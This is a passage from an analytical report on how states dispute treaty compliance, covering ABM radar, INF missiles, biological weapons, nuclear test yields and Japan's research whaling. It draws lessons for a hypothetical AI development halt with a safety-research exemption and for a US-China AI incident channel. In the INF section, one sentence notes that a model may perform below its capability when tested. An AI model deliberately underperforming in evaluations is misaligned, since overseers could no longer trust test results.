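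In National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, Soviet officials complained in turn that the United States had put a large new radar into service at Thule in Greenland, outside American territory. The United States replied that it was only modernising an older radar, which the treaty allowed.

The two governments had a forum for such complaints, the Standing Consultative Commission, where their delegations met in private. It could settle nothing unless both agreed. The Americans raised Krasnoyarsk there in 1983, and the Soviets replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In August 1988, a five-yearly review of the treaty in Geneva ended without agreement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, the United States declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until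 the Soviets dismantled the radar, and threatened to declare a material breach.

The Soviet Union offered several compromises and at one point assigned the station to its Academy of Sciences, but the United States insisted on demolition. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission and the Soviets determined not to make one. In a memo published by the U.S. State Department, American diplomats suggested a gentler solution, in which the Soviets could dismantle the radar, keep some of the investment for other uses, and receive a joint statement expressing satisfaction with the treaty.

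In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised President Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament in October that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", had been an open violation. Demolition of the thirty-storey building had begun by May 1990.

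### "Other physical principles"

While the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of violating the treaty at Krasnoyarsk, it was seeking more freedom for itself under the same treaty. Article V banned both countries from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. In a separate agreed statement, the parties had agreed to discuss specific limits on any future defences "based on other physical principles". In 1983 President Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme into defences that might include lasers in space.

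On the traditional, narrow reading, Article V of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned space-based defences of every kind, and the agreed statement concerned only new technology in fixed, land-based systems. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broad reading, under which Article V covered only the technology of 1972. On this reading, either country could develop and test a laser weapon in space and would need the other's agreement only to deploy it.

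The evidence consisted mostly of American documents. The administration held the classified record of the negotiations, and the Senate had the public record of its ratification debate. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, studied both and called the broad reading "fully justified by the treaty text and its negotiating history". The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* notes that both countries had nevertheless followed the narrow reading for fifteen years. Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, studied the ratification record and concluded the opposite. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy* reports his finding that senators had understood "beyond a reasonable doubt" that they were approving a ban on developing such systems. Nunn also accused Sofaer of leaving out key testimony.

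Supporters of the broad reading sometimes mixed legal and practical arguments. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that the reading was legally correct and, "as important", that it would let the United States investigate SDI technologies faster and more cheaply. The practical benefits were a reason for the United States to prefer the broad reading, but they were not evidence that it was legally correct.

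In an internal memo published by the U.S. State Department, an adviser recommended keeping the narrow reading for the time being because it allowed the whole planned research programme, worth $26 billion over five years. The adviser also recommended preserving the legal case against Krasnoyarsk. If the Soviets did not return to compliance, the memo added, the United States might later "wish to rely upon a reading of the Treaty that gives us greater freedom". The adviser was holding the broad reading in reserve to use against the Soviets. But a treaty's meaning does not change because one party breaks it, and the proper response to a Soviet violation was a countermeasure or suspension.

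No international body ruled on the question, and the Senate did the most to settle it. In 1988, when it approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it attached a condition requiring presidents to interpret that treaty as the executive and the Senate had both understood it at ratification. According to Biden and Ritch, a senator and a Senate aide who had both fought the administration over the issue, the effect was to "repudiate decisively" its theory of treaty interpretation. Congress also restricted funding for tests that the narrow reading forbade. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading.

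By 2001 the United States wanted a nationwide defence against missiles from states such as North Korea. Even the broad reading of the treaty would not have permitted one. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal that December, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

### The range of one missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty barred both parties from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For a cruise missile, range meant the greatest distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. The limit was precise, but it depended on how far a missile could fly, which a short test flight would not reveal. A and B's word "can" raises the same difficulty, since a model may do less in a test than it is capable of.

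For the first decade or so, the parties could check each other's compliance. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, they destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991 under extensive on-site inspection. The inspections ended in 2001, and after that each government had to rely on its own intelligence.

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and President Obama wrote to President Putin about it (PBS, *U.S. accuses Russia of violating arms control treaty by testing cruise missile*, 2014). The accusation did not name the missile. Some outsiders suspected the R-500, until a diplomatic source told the Arms Control Association that the United States did not mean that one. American officials published the Russian designation, 9M729, only in late 2017. According to an opinion piece putting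 the American case in The Moscow Times (2019), the United States had given Russia the dates and coordinates of the tests. Other governments and the public had much less information, so for several years they could not judge the accusation for themselves.

The treaty let a party test a sea- or air-launched cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land. American intelligence officials later said they thought Russia had used this rule by flying the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight could look lawful by itself, but together they showed a ground-launched missile with a banned range.

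Russia at first said it could not tell which missile the United States meant. After the United States named the 9M729, Russia acknowledged the missile but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container and launcher to journalists and foreign officers. The United States did not attend, arguing that nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at its container. The objection was fair, though the United States would have found it harder to refuse if Russia had offered a closer examination of the missile.

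Russia also had complaints of its own about American compliance, and these depended more on the meaning of the text:

- The American missile defence base in Romania used a version of the Mk 41 launcher, which fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. Russia called it a banned launcher. The United States answered that the land version lacked the necessary software and equipment and had never fired a cruise missile.
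- The United States used target missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres to test its defences. It relied on a clause that allowed some booster rockets for research.
- Russia argued that armed drones met the definition of a cruise missile. The United States replied that a drone comes back.

The complaint about launchers was the most substantial of the three. In August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from a land-based Mk 41 launcher, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon said this launcher differed from the one in Romania, but the test still suggests that the Russian worry had some basis.

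The treaty's Special Verification Commission met to discuss these disputes in 2016 and 2017. Like the earlier commission, it could decide nothing unless both governments agreed. The United States repeated its finding in every annual compliance report from 2014 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. NATO's members endorsed the finding in December 2018. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations, citing a material breach, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its obligations in response, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

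Neither government gave up the weapon or the launcher in dispute. DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that Russian violations had created "an intolerable disadvantage" and that the United States now had missiles of the formerly banned ranges near deployment (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*).

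### Biological weapons and the purpose of a laboratory

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has neither a numerical limit nor an inspectorate. It forbids states to make or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory can use the same culture to develop a vaccine or a weapon, so a finding of breach depends on what the people who run the laboratory intend. A state that suspects a breach may consult the other parties under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI.

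In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of killing villagers in Laos and Cambodia with fungal toxins. Refugees had described a "yellow rain" falling from aircraft. The dispute was only about the facts, since nobody argued that the treaties allowed such attacks. The United States had a few samples of leaves and other material in which one laboratory had found the toxins. The governments of Laos and Cambodia, which controlled the sites, did not let United Nations experts in, and in 1982 the experts reported that they could neither prove nor dismiss the allegations.

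The biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues then examined the yellow spots and found that they were mostly pollen. They concluded that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees. Other laboratories mostly failed to find the toxins. Many scientists now think the accusation was mistaken, but the United States has never withdrawn it.

Yet the Soviet Union was breaking the Convention at the time, through a large secret weapons programme that President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. American officials had probably relied on the wrong evidence, and the government they accused was guilty of a different violation. Evidence from the laboratories could have settled the matter, but no foreign inspector had a right to enter them.

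In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia claimed that the United States was financing military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine denied this and described the work as public health and laboratory safety. Russia relied on documents that it said had come from Ukraine, while the accused states controlled most of the laboratories. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention met that September. According to The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*, they reached no consensus, though a large majority of participants rejected the charge.

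In October Russia filed the first complaint under Article VI. It asked the Security Council to set up a commission of Council members that would report to the Convention's review conference, due to open on 28 November. The Russian representative called the vote "a considerable milestone" for the Council (United Nations, 2022). On 2 November only China joined Russia in voting for the proposal. Britain, France and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes in favour, and any one of the three votes against would have vetoed it even if it had received them.

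The accused state and its accuser therefore both voted on whether anyone should investigate the accusation. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement. This rule arguably covered both states, but neither abstained. This is a serious flaw in the procedure, but it probably did not change the result, since Russia failed to persuade even the members who had no side in the matter. Norway's representative, Heimerback (2022), said that her government had reviewed the Russian documents and found mostly "assertions, interpretations" and the like. Norway abstained to avoid setting a bad precedent for future complaints made in good faith. UN disarmament officials had long said that they knew of no biological weapons programmes in Ukraine, according to The New Arab's *Russia fails in UN Security Council bid for Ukraine, US bioweapons inquiry*.

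The Council's vote shows that others give little weight to a government's own determination unless they can examine good evidence for it, which is roughly what Gross's view would predict. The vote was not a finding that the two governments had complied.

### How small a nuclear explosion has to be

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Its text, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), sets no minimum size for an explosion. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) points out that the treaty also does not define a nuclear explosion. These omissions matter because weapons laboratories run experiments that come close to a nuclear explosion. In a subcritical experiment, chemical explosives compress nuclear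 material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. A hydronuclear experiment does start one, but may release less energy than two kilograms of TNT.

The United States reads the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) as a "zero yield" ban, which prohibits any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but allows subcritical experiments. American opponents of the treaty have argued that other states may not accept this reading. The Federation of American Scientists' *CTBT ratification and fact-twisting arguments* quotes their warning that a state with a looser reading could conduct tests with yields of "hundreds of tons".

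The negotiating record is strong evidence against that worry. Kimball's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* collects statements from all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's chief negotiator said in March 1996 that the test ban treaty would ban test explosions "without any threshold". The chief American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, testified under oath in 1999 that Russia had accepted a ban on hydronuclear experiments, and Russian officials told Russia's parliament the same in 2000. Kimball runs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the test ban treaty, but the statements are public, so anyone can hold a government to them. Those from the negotiations also count as supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention.

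The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of China, the United States and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. All five recognised nuclear powers say they observe a moratorium on testing. The treaty's organisation in Vienna already runs more than 300 monitoring stations and shares the data with every signatory. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, note that the network detected all six North Korean tests. But the organisation's inspectors can't visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

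American officials first made a direct public charge of this kind against Russia in 2019. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to zero yield, and attributed this partly to Russia's failure to affirm that standard. At the same event, a White House official complained that Russia's conduct contradicted its own statements about what the treaty banned. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because the second assumes that Russia had accepted the standard. The agency later said more firmly that Russian tests had "created nuclear yield", which Russia denied.

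In October 2025 President Trump ordered the resumption of nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. In February 2026 DiNanno said this referred to secret Russian and Chinese tests, and accused China of conducting one on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden it by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's old test site.

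*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that China called the charge groundless and a "fabrication of pretexts" for American tests. China did not argue that a small enough explosion would be lawful. DiNanno also seemed to think that China accepted the rule, since he said it had hidden the test knowing that testing broke its commitments. The two governments were therefore disputing whether China had carried out the test.

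Shared data did not settle whether the charge was true. Robert Floyd, the head of the Vienna organisation, confirmed that its network had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart. Both were far below the equivalent of about 500 tons of TNT, the smallest explosion the network can identify with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal that could be consistent with an explosion. It could neither confirm nor refute the charge, and it warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it.

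A successfully concealed test would also have produced a weak signal. Liang cites estimates that decoupling in rock, such as the granite at Lop Nur, cuts the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 400-ton test there could look like one of 10 to 20 tons. An innocent tremor would also look small, so the data give other governments little reason to change their minds. PISM (2026), the Polish Institute of International Affairs, infers from the lack of dissent among informed members of Congress that the American agencies were confident in their sources. This is weak evidence because outsiders cannot see those sources.

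If the treaty were in force, its Executive Council of 51 governments could send inspectors if 30 members voted for it, and could ask a state to correct a violation. Until then, no organisation has the authority to inspect Lop Nur or the American site in Nevada without the owner's consent. Political pressure on either government is also limited. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira were certain that the large group of non-aligned states would not criticise China on the basis of American claims.

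The United States has responded by tying its own conduct to what it believes its rivals are doing. According to Space War, Yeaw said that "equal basis" presumes "a response to a prior standard" set by China and Russia, and did not mean a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere. If American intelligence is wrong, the United States would be matching tests that never took place. China and Russia could then cite the American test to justify their own.

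*The CTBT at 30* (Kimball, 2026) cites an internal plan to carry out the President's order before the end of 2028, which the agency that looks after American warheads drew up in February. As of October 2026, no one had independently confirmed the charges against China and Russia. But in May the United States joined Britain and France in calling for measures to help detect tests "of any yield". On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground in an experiment meant to improve detection of small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Kimball proposes that the nuclear powers install neutron detectors at one another's underground experiments, which would show whether a chain reaction had started. A former head of the same American agency made a similar offer in 2023.

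### Numbers, shared data and equal exposure

| Dispute | Was the rule clear? | Could both sides check the main facts? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Yes on place and direction, less so on purpose | Yes, by satellite | The Soviet Union demolished it |
| "Other physical principles" | No | Mostly, since the dispute was about a text | The United States kept to the narrow reading until it left |
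| 9M729 missile | Yes | No, after inspections ended | Both sides left |
| Yellow rain | Yes, for the attacks alleged | No | Unresolved |
| Laboratories in Ukraine | No | No | The Security Council declined to investigate |
| Very small nuclear tests | Yes in practice, though not in the text | No | Unresolved |

The INF Treaty set a precise range limit, but the parties still disputed whether the 9M729 complied because only Russia could measure the missile's full range. Measurement was also a problem for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons. The treaty was stuck in the Senate for years amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. American scientists had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from far away, using shock waves that had travelled through unfamiliar rock. In 1988 each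 country let the other's scientists measure a test at its site. Two years later the two countries agreed on new verification rules and ratified the treaty.

A clear rule seems to help most when the other side can observe what the rule describes. The Soviet Union could dispute the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar, but not its location. A missile's range, a laboratory's purpose and the cause of a faint tremor are all much easier to dispute than a radar's location. Shared data help only if states can use them to distinguish a violation from something innocent, and the Vienna network's data were not good enough for that in the Chinese case.

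Equal exposure means that both parties would gain and lose about as much from a given reading. It gave the United States some reason for caution in 1985, because the broad reading would also have freed the Soviet Union to test lasers in space. The internal memo also shows concern for the case against Krasnoyarsk. The INF Treaty was less balanced, since Russia has neighbours, including China, that could build the missiles it had given up. Past nuclear testing is also unequal. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests and China 45, so China probably has more to learn from a new one, though Kimball points out that very small explosions would teach any experienced nuclear power little about new warheads. In these cases equal exposure seems to have mattered less than whether the other side could see the facts.

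None of the six disputes clearly shows a government giving up something valuable because others rejected its reading of a treaty. The closest case is Krasnoyarsk, where the Soviet Union publicly admitted the breach and gave up an expensive radar that would have filled a gap in its warning system. Gorbachev attached no further conditions to his promise to dismantle it, but the United States had refused to sign new arms agreements until the radar was gone, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that the demolition was meant to clear the way for one.

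Argument may still have contributed. Shevardnadze told parliament that the Soviet Union had been fighting to preserve the treaty while it was breaking it. Soviet diplomats were demanding that the Americans keep strictly to the text, and the radar made that demand hard to take seriously. Shevardnadze's admission also won some trust. An American official told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the straighter the Soviets could be on such issues, "the greater the degree of confidence". Chayes and Chayes expect argument to work through gains of this kind, but nobody can separate its effect here from the effect of the threat.

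The United States gave up less by retreating from the broad reading, since the internal memo said the narrow reading allowed everything the government then planned to do. The pressure to retreat also came mainly from senators who could withhold money, and a government without an independent legislature would not face that pressure.

These results cannot show how often governments comply with treaties that they apply themselves. The four treaties are included because their disputes were famous, and complaints settled quietly seldom become famous. In the 1970s, for example, Soviet officials complained in the Standing Consultative Commission that American shelters over missile silos blocked the view from satellites, and the Americans made the shelters smaller. The results could also err in the opposite direction, because they leave out any violations that nobody has discovered. Nor are the six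 disputes independent. The United States was the accuser or the accused in all six, and its quarrel over Krasnoyarsk affected how it read the rest of the same treaty.

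## The whaling moratorium and its exemption for research

Since 1986 a moratorium has set commercial whaling catch limits at zero, but each government may still issue its own permits to kill whales for research. This arrangement is probably the closest past case to a halt on AI development that exempts safety research. In the long dispute over Japanese whaling, governments agreed on how many whales Japan had killed but disagreed about why, whereas the arms control disputes were mostly about what had happened.

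### A ban with two ways around it

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) has one member from each party to the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (Centre for International Law, 1946). The Commission can change the treaty's detailed rules on catches with three quarters of the votes cast. In 1982 it used this power to set commercial catch limits for all whale stocks at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. Members promised to reassess the decision by 1990, but have never raised the limits above zero.

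Under Article V, a government is not bound by a change if it objects in time, normally within ninety days. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium. Norway and the Soviet Union kept their objections, but Japan withdrew its own in 1986 after the United States threatened it with sanctions.

Article VIII is the other way around the ban. Under it a government may, "notwithstanding anything contained in this Convention", permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", subject to whatever limits on number and other conditions it "thinks fit". The government must report the permits but needs nobody's approval. Permit holders must process the whales as far as practicable, which lets them sell the meat.

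Governments made little use of this article while commercial whaling was legal. According to WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*, Japan took 840 whales under research permits in the 31 years before the moratorium, about 27 a year. From 1987 to 2019 it took about 17,600, roughly 550 a year. Iceland, Norway and South Korea also issued research permits in the moratorium's first years. Past use of an exemption is therefore a poor guide to how much governments will use it once they ban the main activity.

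### What Japan planned and what it caught

Japan's first Antarctic research programme began in the season after the moratorium took effect for Japan. The planned catches below come from the Institute of Cetacean Research, the Japanese body that ran the programmes, and the averages are calculated from the IWC's *Total catches*.

| Programme | Where and when | Planned catch per year | Average catch per year |
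|---|---|---|---|
| JARPA | Antarctic, 1987–2005 | Up to 330, later 440 | 379 |
| JARPA II | Antarctic, 2005–2014 | Up to 1,035 | 435 |
| NEWREP-A | Antarctic, 2015–2019 | 333 | 334 |
| JARPN | North Pacific, 1994–1999 | 100 | 83 |
| JARPN II | North Pacific, 2000–2016 | Up to 380 | 260 |
| NEWREP-NP | North Pacific, 2017–2019 | 304 | 216 |

The Institute says openly that a major aim was to collect data for a future return to commercial whaling. That aim was legitimate, since the moratorium calls for a review based on scientific advice. But the formula for catch limits that the Commission adopted in 1994 needs only estimates of whale numbers and past catches. The Institute answers that biological data, such as the age at which whales mature, reduce the uncertainty in the simulations that test the formula, and so might justify higher catches.

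The Commission passed resolutions urging governments to consider research methods that do not kill whales, but its resolutions are only recommendations. Its Scientific Committee, made up mainly of scientists nominated by governments, reviews proposed permits but cannot block them. When its members disagree, it generally does not adopt the majority's view. In 2005, 63 participants refused to review JARPA II because the Committee had not finished assessing the previous programme, but Japan issued the permits anyway.

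Japan made one concession. In 2007 it suspended its plan to kill humpback whales at the request of the Commission's chair. This is only weak evidence of persuasion, because Japan had not yet caught any humpbacks and it went on issuing permits for them.

### How the dispute reached a court

The whaling convention has no clause on settling disputes, so Australia could sue Japan only because both had separately accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Japan tried to rely on an exception in Australia's acceptance for disputes linked to undecided maritime boundaries, since part of the hunt took place in or near waters that Australia claims off Antarctica. The court unanimously rejected this argument in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) because Japan claimed no rights in those waters, so the two countries had no boundary to settle.

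Australia sued in May 2010 and the Court ruled in March 2014. In the four Antarctic seasons between those dates, Japan killed 794 whales.

### Judging a purpose by the numbers

Japan argued that the government issuing a permit was best placed to judge the research, and that the Court could intervene only if the decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. The Court replied that whether a permit is for scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". The treaty's wording supports the Court, because "thinks fit" applies to the number of whales and the conditions of the permit, not to its purpose. Near the end of the hearings, Japan accepted that its decision had to be objectively reasonable, which made the Court's task easier.

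Australia argued for a narrow reading of the exemption because the convention protects whales, and Japan argued for a broad one because the convention also provides for whaling. The Court adopted neither reading, and it refused to treat the Commission's resolutions as an agreed interpretation because many had passed without Japan's support. But it found that Japan had a duty to cooperate with the Commission, and so had to give due regard to the requests to consider non-lethal methods.

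The judges then asked whether JARPA II involved scientific research and, if so, whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. They expected Japan to explain the basis for its decision. They did not ask whether the aims were worthwhile or the methods the best available, and they did not need to find bad faith. Officials could have other motives, such as supplying meat, as long as the research aims alone justified the scale of the killing.

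Japan passed the first part of the test, because the Court accepted that the programme could broadly be called research. It failed the second part largely because of its sample sizes. One aim was to detect changes in the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. Japan's scientists calculated that they needed 663 whales a year to detect a decline of 1.5 per cent a year within six years, but only 87 a year to detect it within twelve. Detecting a decline of 2 per cent a year within six years required 348. Australia did not dispute the formula, but the scientists had chosen the inputs, mostly without giving reasons, and their choices kept producing a total of about 850. The judges thought this supported Australia's claim that Japan had picked the total first.

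Other evidence pointed the same way:

- Japan doubled its target for minke whales before the Scientific Committee had finished reviewing the earlier programme, although the two programmes had much the same aims.
- It planned to take 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year, when its own calculations called for at least 131 of each for one of the measurements.
- It caught 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in seven seasons, but never revised its targets or aims.
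- It produced no study of whether it could kill fewer whales by using other methods more. A paper it submitted in 2007 called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover costs.
- After killing about 3,600 minke whales, it could point to two peer-reviewed papers, one using data from seven whales and the other from two.

The Court held, by twelve votes to four, that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and that Japan had broken the moratorium. It ordered Japan to revoke them and issue no more under JARPA II. Judges Owada, Abraham, Bennouna and Yusuf dissented.

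*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf* (2014) objected that "reasonableness" was a standard from outside the treaty and that the Court should not have reviewed the design of a scientific programme. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada* (2014) disagreed with the majority about the convention's basic character and how to interpret it. It also criticised the Court for making Japan justify itself, when international law presumes that states act in good faith. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argued that the majority had not explained this change in the burden of proof nearly enough. That criticism seems fair, but making Japan justify itself was sensible, because only Japan knew why it had chosen a sample of 850 minke whales.

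Japan lost over the number of whales, even though Article VIII leaves that number to the government, because the judges treated an unexplained number as evidence about the purpose, which the article does not leave to the government. Cannizzaro (2016), in *Proportionality and Margin of Appreciation in the Whaling Case*, describes the method as combining deference to the state with a test of proportionality. That fits what the judges did, since they let Japan choose its aims but checked whether those aims required killing so many whales.

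### A smaller programme, then withdrawal

Japan said on the day of the judgment that it would comply (UK Human Rights Blog, *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program*, 2014), and it caught no whales in the Antarctic the next season. But Payne (2014) pointed out in *Australia v. Japan* that the ruling did not affect the North Pacific hunt or rule out new research permits. In October 2015 Japan excluded disputes about living resources of the sea from its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Its fleet then returned to the Antarctic under a revised programme, NEWREP-A.

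The judgment led Japan to cut the number of minke whales it claimed to need to 333 a year, about a third of the old maximum, but its actual catch soon rose. Japan had averaged 199 whales a year in the last four seasons of JARPA II, when protesters were harassing its ships, and it averaged 334 under the new programme.

Japan left the Commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. *高谈海洋“生态”的日本，为何跟鲸鱼过不去？* (宦, 2026), a hostile commentary in China's *People's Daily*, presents the withdrawal as Japan's response to the Court. But Japan has killed fewer whales since leaving, and it has stopped hunting in the Antarctic. It killed 640 whales under research permits in 2018, counting the Antarctic season that began that year. Its commercial catch was 307 in 2020, 303 in 2021 and 270 in 2022.

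Weak demand is probably part of the reason. Japan's whaling factory ship called at Fukuoka in August 2026 to encourage people there to eat whale meat (Fukuoka Now, *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut*, 2026). Norway was also still whaling in 2026 (Groves, *More pregnant whales killed by Norway as latest hunt season ends*, 2026). Iceland, which relies on a disputed reservation to the moratorium, had caught 90 of its quota of 150 fin whales by 20 September (星島日報, *冰島捕鯨季受惡劣天氣影響，至今已捕獲90頭長鬚鯨難達配額*, 2026).

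### Whether the moratorium worked

Judged by the number of whales killed, the moratorium has been a success. The IWC figures for commercial and research whaling add up to 6,361 whales in 1986, 348 in 1988 and 999 in 2022. Even the 1986 figure was low by earlier standards. In 1978–79, the quotas for minke and sperm whales in the Southern Hemisphere alone totalled 11,096, according to Statistics Norway's *International Whaling Statistics*.

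The law does not explain all of the decline in whaling, because the Soviet Union took 3,028 of the whales in the 1986 total and then stopped, although its objection meant that the moratorium never bound it. Japan's catch fell from 2,769 in 1986 to 241 in 1988, then climbed under research permits to a peak of 1,243 in 2005, almost half of its 1986 catch. Norway took about 15,400 whales under its objection from 1993 to 2022, somewhat fewer than Japan took while accepting the moratorium and issuing its own research permits.

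A defender of Article VIII could reply that without it, Japan would have kept its objection to the moratorium or left the International Whaling Commission in the 1980s, and might have killed more whales. That is possible. Japan's catches have been small since it left in 2019, but the market for whale meat was much larger in the 1980s.

### An exemption for safety research

Suppose A and B halt "all frontier training except for purposes of safety research", and each issues its own permits. A laboratory in B gets a permit to train a model ten times larger than any existing one, to find out whether a method for preventing deception still works at that size. This is a real safety question, so A could not plausibly claim that the training involved no research.

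A could still ask B the kinds of questions the judges asked Japan. Did the laboratory check whether existing models of different sizes would show the same trend? Why does it need a model ten times larger, when one twice as large might do? When does the programme end, and will other researchers see the results? The laboratory's answers may depend on how precise a result it wants. As with the 663 and 87 whales, a modest change in the desired precision could greatly change how much training it says it needs.

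But B might have good answers to all these questions and still defeat the halt. The Court compares a programme with its stated aims, and the laboratory may really need a very large model to study very large models. Safety research can also make a model more useful, for example by making it follow instructions more reliably. A and B would therefore do better to limit the total computing power each may use under permits, and to forbid training beyond the current best for any purpose. Some dangers may appear only in larger models, though, and nobody could study those during the halt.

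Halt conditions should also cover what exempted research produces. Sales of whale meat helped to pay for Japan's research programmes, and a permitted training run would leave a state with a valuable model. A ban on selling or deploying such models, or using them to develop others, would give laboratories less reason to stretch the exemption. It would be harder to enforce than a ban on selling whale meat, because a state could secretly use a model inside its own laboratories.

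Japan lost largely because of a research plan it had to submit before issuing permits. A and B could require a similar plan, with reasons for the size of each run, at least sixty days before training starts. Without a court, A could use the plan only to challenge B's permit, much as the Scientific Committee could only comment on Japan's. For the largest permitted runs, the parties could require approval from scientists on both sides. But A could then block useful safety work just to slow B down, so smaller runs should need only the plan.

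## What AI agreements and proposals leave each state to decide

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but they have not promised each other to stop or slow AI development. Use of the channel depends on a decision that an incident has happened, which the published texts leave to each government.

### One arrangement in two texts

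The channel began as an American proposal. At talks shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, US officials suggested a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, as ABC News reported in *Bessent* (2026). After the visit, which ran from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own account of the results.

The American account is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The full Chinese account is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI, which differ in a few words.

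| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits "related to SI" | Risks and benefits "related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese list of eight results includes no agreement about terminology.

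The two texts probably cover the same technology, because President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI. But most people in the field use the term for systems far more capable than any human. An American official who did not want to report an accident with an ordinary model could say that it was not an "SI incident". China could reply that the channel covers all AI, and each government could cite its own published text. Under the Vienna Convention, a term has a special meaning only if the parties intended one, and a fact sheet from one government is weak evidence of what both intended.

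Those rules may not apply, since neither text reads like a treaty. The two governments agreed to talk and to set up a channel, but neither text obliges them to report anything through it.

### Who decides that an incident has happened

The White House fact sheet does not specify what would count as an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and neither does the Chinese text. By mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

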